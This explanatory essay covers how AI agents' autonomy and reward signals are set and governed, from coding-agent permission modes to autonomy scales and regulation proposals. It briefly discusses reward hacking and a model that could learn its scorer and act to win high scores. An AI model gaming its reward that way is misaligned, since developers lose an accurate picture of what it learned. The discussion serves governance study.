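# Governing the agency and reward signals granted to advanced AI systems

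## What autonomy and reward signals are, and who sets them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and chooses its later actions based on earlier results. For example, an agent might read a bug report, search the code, try a repair and, if that fails, try another. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve, review or take over. People decide how much autonomy to give it, and they also decide which behaviour earns a high score during training. That score is the reward signal, and training uses it to change the model. Much of the debate about governing advanced AI concerns who makes these two decisions and whether anyone else can check them.

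### A coding agent at work

More agents in use today write software than do anything else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that software engineering makes up nearly half of tool use among customers building on the company's Claude models. A coding agent is therefore a good running example, and *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes one in full.

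Each task begins with a bug report and a copy of the broken project in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where mistakes harm nothing outside it. The agent observes only text, first the bug report and then the output of its own commands, such as file contents, error messages, and test logs. It never sees the whole state of the machine, so it has to run commands to find what it needs. Its actions are shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), edits to chosen lines of a file, searches with a few tools, and a "submit" command that ends the attempt. A set of tests then runs on the edited code, and the agent scores 1 if the code passes them and 0 if it doesn't.

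Inside the sandbox, the agent never has to ask permission. On a real programmer's machine it might delete files or send data somewhere, so the product around the model has rules about when to ask. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, calls these permission modes. In Manual mode, the software asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode allows edits inside the project folder without a prompt. In plan mode, the agent can read and propose changes, but it normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The model, the tools and the bug can be identical in all four modes, with only the agent's autonomy changing.

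### Capability, agency and autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do if allowed to try, while its agency is the extent to which it pursues goals over time and chooses its own steps, regardless of its permissions.

Writers define agents and autonomy in different ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions of an agent from computer science and treat autonomy as a system's capacity to act without outside direction. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as the developer's decision about how far the agent is built to run without its user. This second definition is more useful for governance because a developer or user can change a permission with a setting, whereas changing what a model tends to do usually means training it again.

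A system can easily have a lot of one of the three properties and little of another. A very strong model that may only answer questions might be able to repair the bug from start to finish, but it has no tools, so a person has to carry out every suggestion. If the same model has tools but must consult the user before each action, it has plenty of capability and agency but very little autonomy. Feng and colleagues also describe the reverse, an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background unsupervised. The robot vacuum cleaner that Chai and Railton (2025) discuss in *Agency in Humans and AI* falls somewhere in between. It can do only one thing, but it has a small amount of agency because it maps the room, starts itself now and then to check for dust, and switches itself off.

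An employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a scheme for companies on that parallel, rating what an agent can do separately from what it may do. In the text, a weaker system might get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but the table caps an agent's autonomy at the level matching its capability. Under that cap, the unsupervised calculator agent would need a person to invoke it every time. The cap seems sensible where mistakes have serious consequences, but rather pointless elsewhere.

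According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how well an agent does the work, but not how much user involvement it requires along the way.

Agency is harder to define than either of the others, and it probably isn't one quantity. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* splits it into five dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and the power to affect the world without someone else's help, and a system can rank high on one and low on another. As Chai and Railton point out, the people operating present systems mostly still supply the final goal, and the system is free to choose sub-goals and plans. For example, a programmer says which bug to fix, and the agent decides which files to read, which theory to try first and when to give up on it.

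### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries actions and the training process then makes highly scored behaviour more likely. In the setup of Golubev and colleagues one round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a bug and lets the model attempt it ten times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly by chance.
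2. The tests score each finished attempt 1 or 0.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the ten. Suppose three attempts pass. The average is 0.3, and after dividing by the spread of the scores (about 0.46) each passing attempt gets roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65.
4. An optimisation step adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the text of the passing attempts becomes a little more likely in those situations and the text of the failing ones a little less.
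5. The next round starts with the altered model, and so on over thousands of bugs.

This arithmetic leaves out a further penalty for attempts that take too many steps. If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, the comparison comes out at zero and the program drops them, since they offer nothing to learn from. The method also assigns credit crudely. It applies one number to everything the model wrote in an attempt, so the edit that fixed the bug and the pointless detour before it get the same credit. *CodeLift* (2026) presents a method that scores snapshots of the code during an attempt, so that a useful step keeps its credit even if a later step breaks something.

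Golubev and colleagues used this procedure to raise an open model's score from 11% to 39% on a standard set of real bug reports. About nine points of the gain came from a warm-up phase before reinforcement learning, when they trained the model on its own successful attempts, largely to stop it from issuing badly formatted commands. Those scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but *CodeLift*, from October 2026, still calls the all-tests-pass reward a standard recipe.

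Textbooks write the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase as

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here t counts the agent's steps, starting from 0, and rₜ is the reward at step t. In the bug example, rₜ is zero at every step before the last. Σₜ adds up the rewards over the whole attempt. E is the expectation, or average, over all the ways an attempt could go, since both the model's choices and the environment's responses can vary. J is the resulting average score. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each reward by γᵗ shrinks later rewards more.

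Gamma therefore sets how far ahead consequences count in training. A reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps adds about 0.005 to the sum with γ = 0.9, about 0.61 with γ = 0.99, and about 0.95 with γ = 0.999. At 0.9, a plan whose only reward comes at step 50 would have little effect on the optimisation step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, call such an agent "myopic". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that is serving a dense crowd of users while its battery runs low. Staying put earns the most immediate reward, and flying off to recharge is the better choice only if later rewards carry enough weight.

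Golubev and colleagues, who train an agent built on a language model, include γ in their definition of the problem but add up the rewards without discounting, which amounts to γ = 1. In their setup, the horizon ends with the attempt, when the agent submits or runs out of turns. The sum therefore excludes any trouble the repair causes the project a month later, whatever the value of γ. How far ahead such an agent's training reaches depends on the length of the training tasks as well as on γ.

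### Reward and goal

Training with reward doesn't require the agent to want reward the way a worker wants wages. In the coding example, the model chooses each action based on the bug report, its earlier actions and what those actions printed. It doesn't see the score, because the tests produce that after the attempt is over. The optimisation step then uses the score to alter the model. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the calmest dogs of each litter ends up with calm dogs, whether or not the dogs want to be kept.

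Dung distinguishes between habitual and goal-directed control. Under habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to go well in which situations, without representing the outcome that made them go well. Under goal-directed control, it represents possible outcomes and their value, and works out which action leads to the best one. Reward can shape either. A goal-directed model may still have learned to pursue any of several outcomes, such as a working program, a set of passing tests, or a high score from whatever does the scoring. As long as these coincide in training, the optimisation step reinforces them equally, and no one can tell from the scores which one the model has learned. These outcomes differ when, for instance, a test is faulty.

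Reward could still become the goal. Dung thinks it is sometimes useful to interpret reinforcement learning systems as aiming to maximise reward. A language model is also trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, so it could in principle learn what the scorer is like and act to get high scores from it. Training would strengthen that behaviour too, if it scored well. Experiments would have to establish which of these happens in a given model, since the formula for J doesn't settle it.

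### Where the score comes from

Developers draw rewards from four main sources:

- Human ratings: people judge outputs, and a "reward model" trained to reflect their preferences then scores new ones, a method that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes.
- A model's ratings: another AI model grades the output, often against written principles.
- Automatic checks: a program tests the result, as in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where a bug-fixing agent gets +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. A reward of this sort is a verifiable reward.
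- Outcomes in the world: the developer turns what happens in real use into a score, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, do with users' responses to a coding agent.

For bug fixing, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist, with the other signals in support. Someone still has to decide how to score those results. *CodeLift* points out that one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same function, so the share of tests passed can be a poor measure of a repair's quality, even though it looks fairer than all-or-nothing scoring.

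Commercial developers combine reward signals from different sources. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind a widely used code editor, lists rewards for correct and concise code, coding style and communication. It also lists penalties for things like creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and a length penalty that rises faster with extra effort on easy tasks than on long ones. Each reward or penalty is a proxy for something the company cares about, and a model can sometimes score well on the proxy without doing what the company wants, which researchers call reward hacking.

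### Who decides

Several people make decisions about a model's reward and autonomy between the first plan for it and the moment it edits someone's file as an agent.

| Decision | Who usually holds it | In the coding-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the model, and for what | The developer's management | Paying for a training run aimed at long coding tasks |
| Tasks and reward signal | The developer's research staff | Which bugs, which tests, which penalties |
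| Whether to release the model | The developer's management | How good the evaluation results must be |
| Tools and default permissions | The developer's management and product staff | Auto mode as the starting mode |
| The most an agent may do in an organisation | The business deploying it | Switching auto mode off for all employees |
| Permissions in one session | The user | Choosing a mode, approving an action, interrupting |
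| Outer limits on everyone above | The state | Legal duties on developers and deployers |

Research staff have more say over autonomy and rewards than an outsider might expect, and they keep making decisions during training. Cursor's researchers watch the model for new habits and add rewards as needed, for example after it began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments. Jackson and colleagues, also at Cursor, describe a process that can release a new version of the model every five hours, after automatic evaluations. Management can hardly review each release at that pace, so the most important decision is which evaluations to use. Users' reactions also feed into the reward, so users help train the next version without seeing the scoring rule.

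One of Cursor's corrections shows that decisions about reward and autonomy are not fully separate. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and code it didn't write could not be penalised. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and the share of responses containing edits kept falling until staff noticed and changed the reward function. Permission prompts come from the software around the model, but the model itself generates clarifying questions, so its training affects when it asks them. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

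The deploying business knows things that the developer can't, chiefly how much harm a mistake would do. Zheng and colleagues, all at the oil company ExxonMobil, make the permitted level of autonomy depend on risk and on whether someone can undo the action. Someone can undo a coding agent's changes if the agent commits them to a version-control system, which keeps the old version, but can't undo the commands an agent sends to a chemical process.

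Users give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people new to Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it worked. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. The data come from one company studying its own product, and the conclusion rests partly on how long the agent ran without interruption, which Anthropic acknowledges is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, which changes how much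 autonomy the agent has for every user who never opens the settings. An administrator can still forbid that mode for a whole organisation, and a user can switch back to Manual.

Governments are less directly involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, which both classify AI systems by overall risk and set out safeguards in proportion. They think both need to address more fully what is new about agents. A business or a regulator can check an agent's permissions by reading the settings and watching what it does, but the developer normally keeps the reward function internal, and outsiders learn about it from what the company chooses to publish.

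## Whether progress toward general AI depends on what people permit

General AI means a system that is able across most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. If developers could reach it only by giving agents more room to act and better scores to learn from, then whoever controls permissions and rewards would also control the pace of progress. The argument for this has four steps:

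1. Useful human-made training data is running short.
2. Further ability therefore has to come from systems that act and receive scores based on the results.
3. People grant the actions and choose the scores.
4. Progress therefore depends on what people grant.

"Progress" could mean growth in a model's capability, its deployment (how widely people use it, and with how much autonomy) or its economic effect, and withholding permission might limit any of these. A hospital that keeps agents out of its records prevents deployment there, but it affects the model's capability only if the developer would have trained the model on what happened there.

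The term "general AI" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, a system that had to ask permission before every step could not qualify, however capable it was, because it would not be highly autonomous. Progress toward general AI would then depend on permission by definition. The question is more substantive if general AI is defined by capability alone.

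### The supply of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also write that progress from imitating human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figure.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, arrived and developers were increasing their focus on reinforcement learning. That fits Silver and Sutton's account, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from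 reinforcement learning rather than from other changes developers made in 2024.

The argument would probably hold without a data shortage, because Silver and Sutton also think that imitating humans limits what an agent can learn. If human experts score an agent's actions, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. They suggest that an agent trained on the human reasoning of 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newton's terms. Physicists got beyond Newton by running experiments, and more text from his period would not have been enough.

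### Experience as a source of capability

Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated 100 million more by trying steps in a formal proving system, which accepts or rejects each one. Unlike a fixed stock of human proofs, data like this can keep improving as the agent does.

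They expect agents of this kind to learn from long streams of experience. Unlike the coding agent, whose training attempts end with the repair, a health agent connected to wearable devices could track someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on the results. Some of its steps might bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, but still help later.

The agents would also run code and use a computer through the same screens as a person, and some would operate a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

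Finally, their rewards would be "grounded", or based on the consequences of an action. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it gives an ungrounded reward, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded one. Silver and Sutton list many other possible signals, including exam results, profits, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels, and sketch a reward that adjusts to users' feedback.

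Each of these requires somebody's cooperation. The wearable's owner must share months of data, the laboratory must let software move the arm, and the school must release the exam results. If ability beyond the human level comes from this sort of experience, people outside AI companies control much of what developers need.

*Reward Is Enough*, which Silver and Sutton wrote with two others in 2021, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal pursued in a complex environment may require a wide variety of skills. This hypothesis is about what would be sufficient, but progress would depend on permission only if experience were also necessary. The 2025 paper comes closer to that claim when it says imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. It doesn't rule out combining imitation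 with experience, however, and AlphaProof itself began with human proofs.

How much progress depends on permission is partly a question of how rich an agent's environment must be. Silver and Sutton recall that earlier agents mastered Go, chess, poker and several video games in simulation, but never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Language models gained their breadth from human text, and Silver and Sutton hope to combine that breadth with learning from real experience. But if a language model can get most of the benefit of such experience from a proof checker and a sandbox, its developer needs very little from anyone else.

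### Rewards that need no outside consent

Rewards for mathematics and code can be computed automatically and with few resources. A proof checker or test suite can score millions of attempts without needing a patient, customer or regulator to agree.

OpenAI's recent results in mathematics suggest how far a model can get with almost no access to the outside world. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reports solutions to or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. The text the model generated to find these results would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's list prices, according to a company statement quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

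A much larger release followed on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven, and for most problems people supplied little more than a problem statement and computing time.

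Checking is not always easy, even in mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others within a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the release also included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check. As models get better at writing formal proofs, programs can score more problems that once needed an expert, and developers can use those scores as rewards.

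The manuscripts show what a finished model can do, while AlphaProof is better evidence of how a model can learn to do it. Together they weaken the conclusion that progress depends on what "people" grant. In mathematics, the managers and research staff of one company choose which actions a model can take and how it is scored, and their private decision may be enough for progress. A company can also restrict itself, as OpenAI did when it paused some reinforcement learning after a security incident in July 2026.

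It is less clear that training on mathematics and code produces general ability. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. This is one employer's standard, and the result alone doesn't establish whether the models lacked experience of such work or something else. But it suggests that models can score high on benchmarks and still be mediocre at an ordinary job.

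### Work that needs real access

For some kinds of work, a sandbox is a poor substitute for real-world access. A simulator can estimate the strength of a new material, but finding out whether an exercise plan improves someone's sleep takes a willing person and several months, which extra computing power doesn't shorten. In such areas, a lack of permission can limit a system's capability, because without access the developer has no results to train on.

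Access seems to have mattered in software too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's code output as flat from 2021 to 2024. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working autonomously for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

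The curve doesn't show how much of the results came from permission to run code and how much from more capable models, because permission and capability rose together. Engineers would hardly have let a much weaker model work alone for long. In any case, Anthropic needed no one else's agreement to let Claude run code on its own projects.

### AI research done by AI

AI research matters most to the argument because success there can make AI more capable. It also combines the two situations above. Much of the work is code that a program can test, but agents also need access to a developer's internal software, experiments and training runs, which the developer can grant on its own.

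OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. The Rundown AI reports that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

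The averages hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If ability depended only on the supply of automatic rewards, one might expect the agents to do better at coding.

Researchers at OpenAI still make the larger decisions. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, the staff OpenAI interviewed still complained about agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the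 company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. It estimates that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude does nearly all the work of fixing a broken data pipeline. It finds the fault, repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer for permission to deploy it.

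These figures measure how much work agents do, but not whether that work makes better models arrive sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to answer that second question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

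The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain it. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

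If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that better algorithms and growing training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up in algorithms of two to three times.

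Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both inputs matter equally and experimental compute stays on its previous trend, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

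Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses the model

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. With C held fixed, tripling software progress requires about 7.4 times the labour. If L and C grow together, three times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate share of a company's computing power.

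This disagreement affects which limits would best slow the work down. If AI labour causes most of the acceleration, limiting what agents may do inside AI companies would slow progress considerably. If experimental compute causes much of it, limits on computing power would do more, and Tadepalli favours rules of that kind. In both cases, progress depends on whether companies are permitted to use their own models internally, and the public normally doesn't see that use.

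METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. The assessment therefore supports the claim that AI speeds up AI researchers, but it gives much less support to the idea that a developer could already hand the whole process over to AI.

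### How much autonomy users grant

Permission from people outside the developers mainly affects deployment. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy users granted a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

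That rise was smooth. Anthropic argues that if it had come only from better models, it should have jumped with each release, so growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The five hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model runs, so Anthropic acknowledges that the figure isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. A user who needs the model to succeed more often has good reason to grant less autonomy than METR's figure might suggest.

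Users probably granted somewhat less autonomy than the models could handle, but the study can't establish how much less. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast. The staff figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people step in less because the model makes fewer mistakes. Permission would then follow capability with a delay.

In a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, which Claude itself classified, 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Lack of permission therefore explains roughly a quarter of the stops. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Broader permissions wouldn't settle those, because the agent needed to know what the user wanted.

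A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of tool uses by agents that customers built on Claude, a figure Anthropic regards as an upper bound. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, so people may grant the most autonomy where the work is hardest to follow.

### Economic effect

Wider permission doesn't automatically create economic value. Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test and review, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A law firm could give an agent access to all its files and still gain little if a lawyer has to repeat the analysis to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes such obstacles to adoption central to its case for gradual change.

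Use can grow quickly where checking is easy. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. But value may not grow as fast as use. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects even this may be too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are.

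## How an agent's autonomy is graded and limited

Limiting an agent's autonomy first requires a way to measure it. Engineers have long used graded scales for this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving cars.

### Three scales

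In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) grade the AI system's role, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They pair each role with the capability that makes it workable, and say that greater capability "unlocks" a role without obliging anyone to use it. For example, a learner driver will still need a car without automation even when perfect self-driving cars exist. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the scale used for self-driving cars to grade how much of the work a system can do alone and how ready its "principal" (whoever directs it) must be to step in.

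Applied to the coding agent, the scales look roughly like this:

| Level | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: the programmer fixes the bug in a text editor | (no such level) | None: the agent does only what the programmer dictates |
| 1 | Tool: it automates small chores, such as renaming a variable | Operator: the programmer plans the repair and calls on the agent for help | Restricted: it does one task alone, such as running the tests |
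| 2 | Consultant: it writes substantial code, but only when asked | Collaborator: both work on the repair, and the programmer can take over at any time | Partial: it does several tasks alone while the programmer stays ready to take control |
| 3 | Collaborator: the two agree on goals and share the work as equals | Consultant: the agent plans and repairs, and asks for the programmer's views | Intermediate: it does most of the work but needs input on critical decisions |
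| 4 | Expert: it leads, and the programmer guides it or does sub-tasks | Approver: it stops only when stuck, or for passwords and consequential actions | High: it does everything in certain circumstances, such as inside a test project |
| 5 | Agent: it is fully autonomous | Observer: the programmer can read the logs and switch it off | Full: it does everything without oversight |

The numbers don't match across the columns, and "consultant" means the AI at level 2 of the first scale but the user at level 3 of the second. At the top level, Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system knows when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues place any agent that consults anyone at level 4 or below. A law that allowed "level 4 agents" would therefore be unclear unless it named the scale.

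In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed level 5 autonomy as not yet unlocked, and thought it would probably require a general system that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But in late 2025, many users were already letting Claude Code run with full automatic approval. The capability levels expected to unlock each level of autonomy are better read as predictions of when that autonomy will work well than as barriers to granting it.

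Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by what a system "can" do, which mixes ability with permission. They also grade three other properties: efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. They place the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at autonomy level 3, but give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1, because it can affect only a game, and Claude a 3. A coding agent in a sandbox and one on a company's live servers may have equal autonomy but very different chances of doing harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for autonomy level 1 and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, for level 4. They don't regard full autonomy as a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

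### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, METR or a private company, use their levels to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. If the developer later added a tool that can change a database, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to reapply, perhaps through a faster review if the change was minor.

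Renewing a certificate would be hard for a model that can change every few hours, as Cursor's can. Renewals would have to be nearly automatic, or one certificate would have to cover many versions.

The proposed test also has a gap, because it measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needed to pass. A weak coding agent that never consults anyone and breaks half the projects it works on would fail alone, pass with advice, and receive only level 3. An issuer would also have to check that the agent stops and asks at the points its certificate specifies.

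### Osogami's limit on unsupervised steps

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that an agent be allowed to take T actions in a row without supervision only once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. If the agent hasn't finished after T actions, it must consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, as are Cohen and co-authors, who would forbid some long-term planning agents altogether. The same rule could apply to lesser harms. For example, coding agents with a good enough record over 49 steps could be allowed to take 50, and after a good enough record at 50, they could take 51.

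The formal version treats the risk of a sequence z as an unknown function g(z), where z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. It also needs a distance d between sequences. Osogami assumes that risk never changes by more than the distance does:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Now let Z₀ be a set of sequences that experience has shown to be "strongly acceptable", meaning safe with a margin of at least ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε for each z₀ in the set. For any new sequence z within distance ε of one of them,

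g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

and z is acceptable. A government would regulate by fixing Z₀, d and ε. In one of Osogami's examples, Z₀ contains all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, d is the difference in length and ε is 1, so agents may take 1,001 actions. If those turn out well over a period of use, they join Z₀.

Osogami prefers this to limits on computing power, though he would keep limits on training compute as one part of a larger framework. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation after training, while it works on a task, and this computation is difficult to cap. Several people may run the same agent in parallel, and an agent may reuse the stored results of an earlier run, so it isn't clear what counts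 as one run. An agent may also train itself on a plan it found by long search and then produce the plan again with very little computation. Actions are easier to limit because the agent can observe them and its designers decide which ones are possible.

The derivation depends entirely on the assumption about risk, which is very strong when d is the difference in length. Two sequences of equal length are then at distance zero, so they must have the same risk, even if one is fifty steps of reading files and the other is fifty steps of editing a hospital's live database. Osogami reduces the problem by excluding actions that could be catastrophic on their own and by setting a separate limit for each type of agent. He acknowledges that harmless steps can still be dangerous in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that when actions are approved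 individually, the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action.

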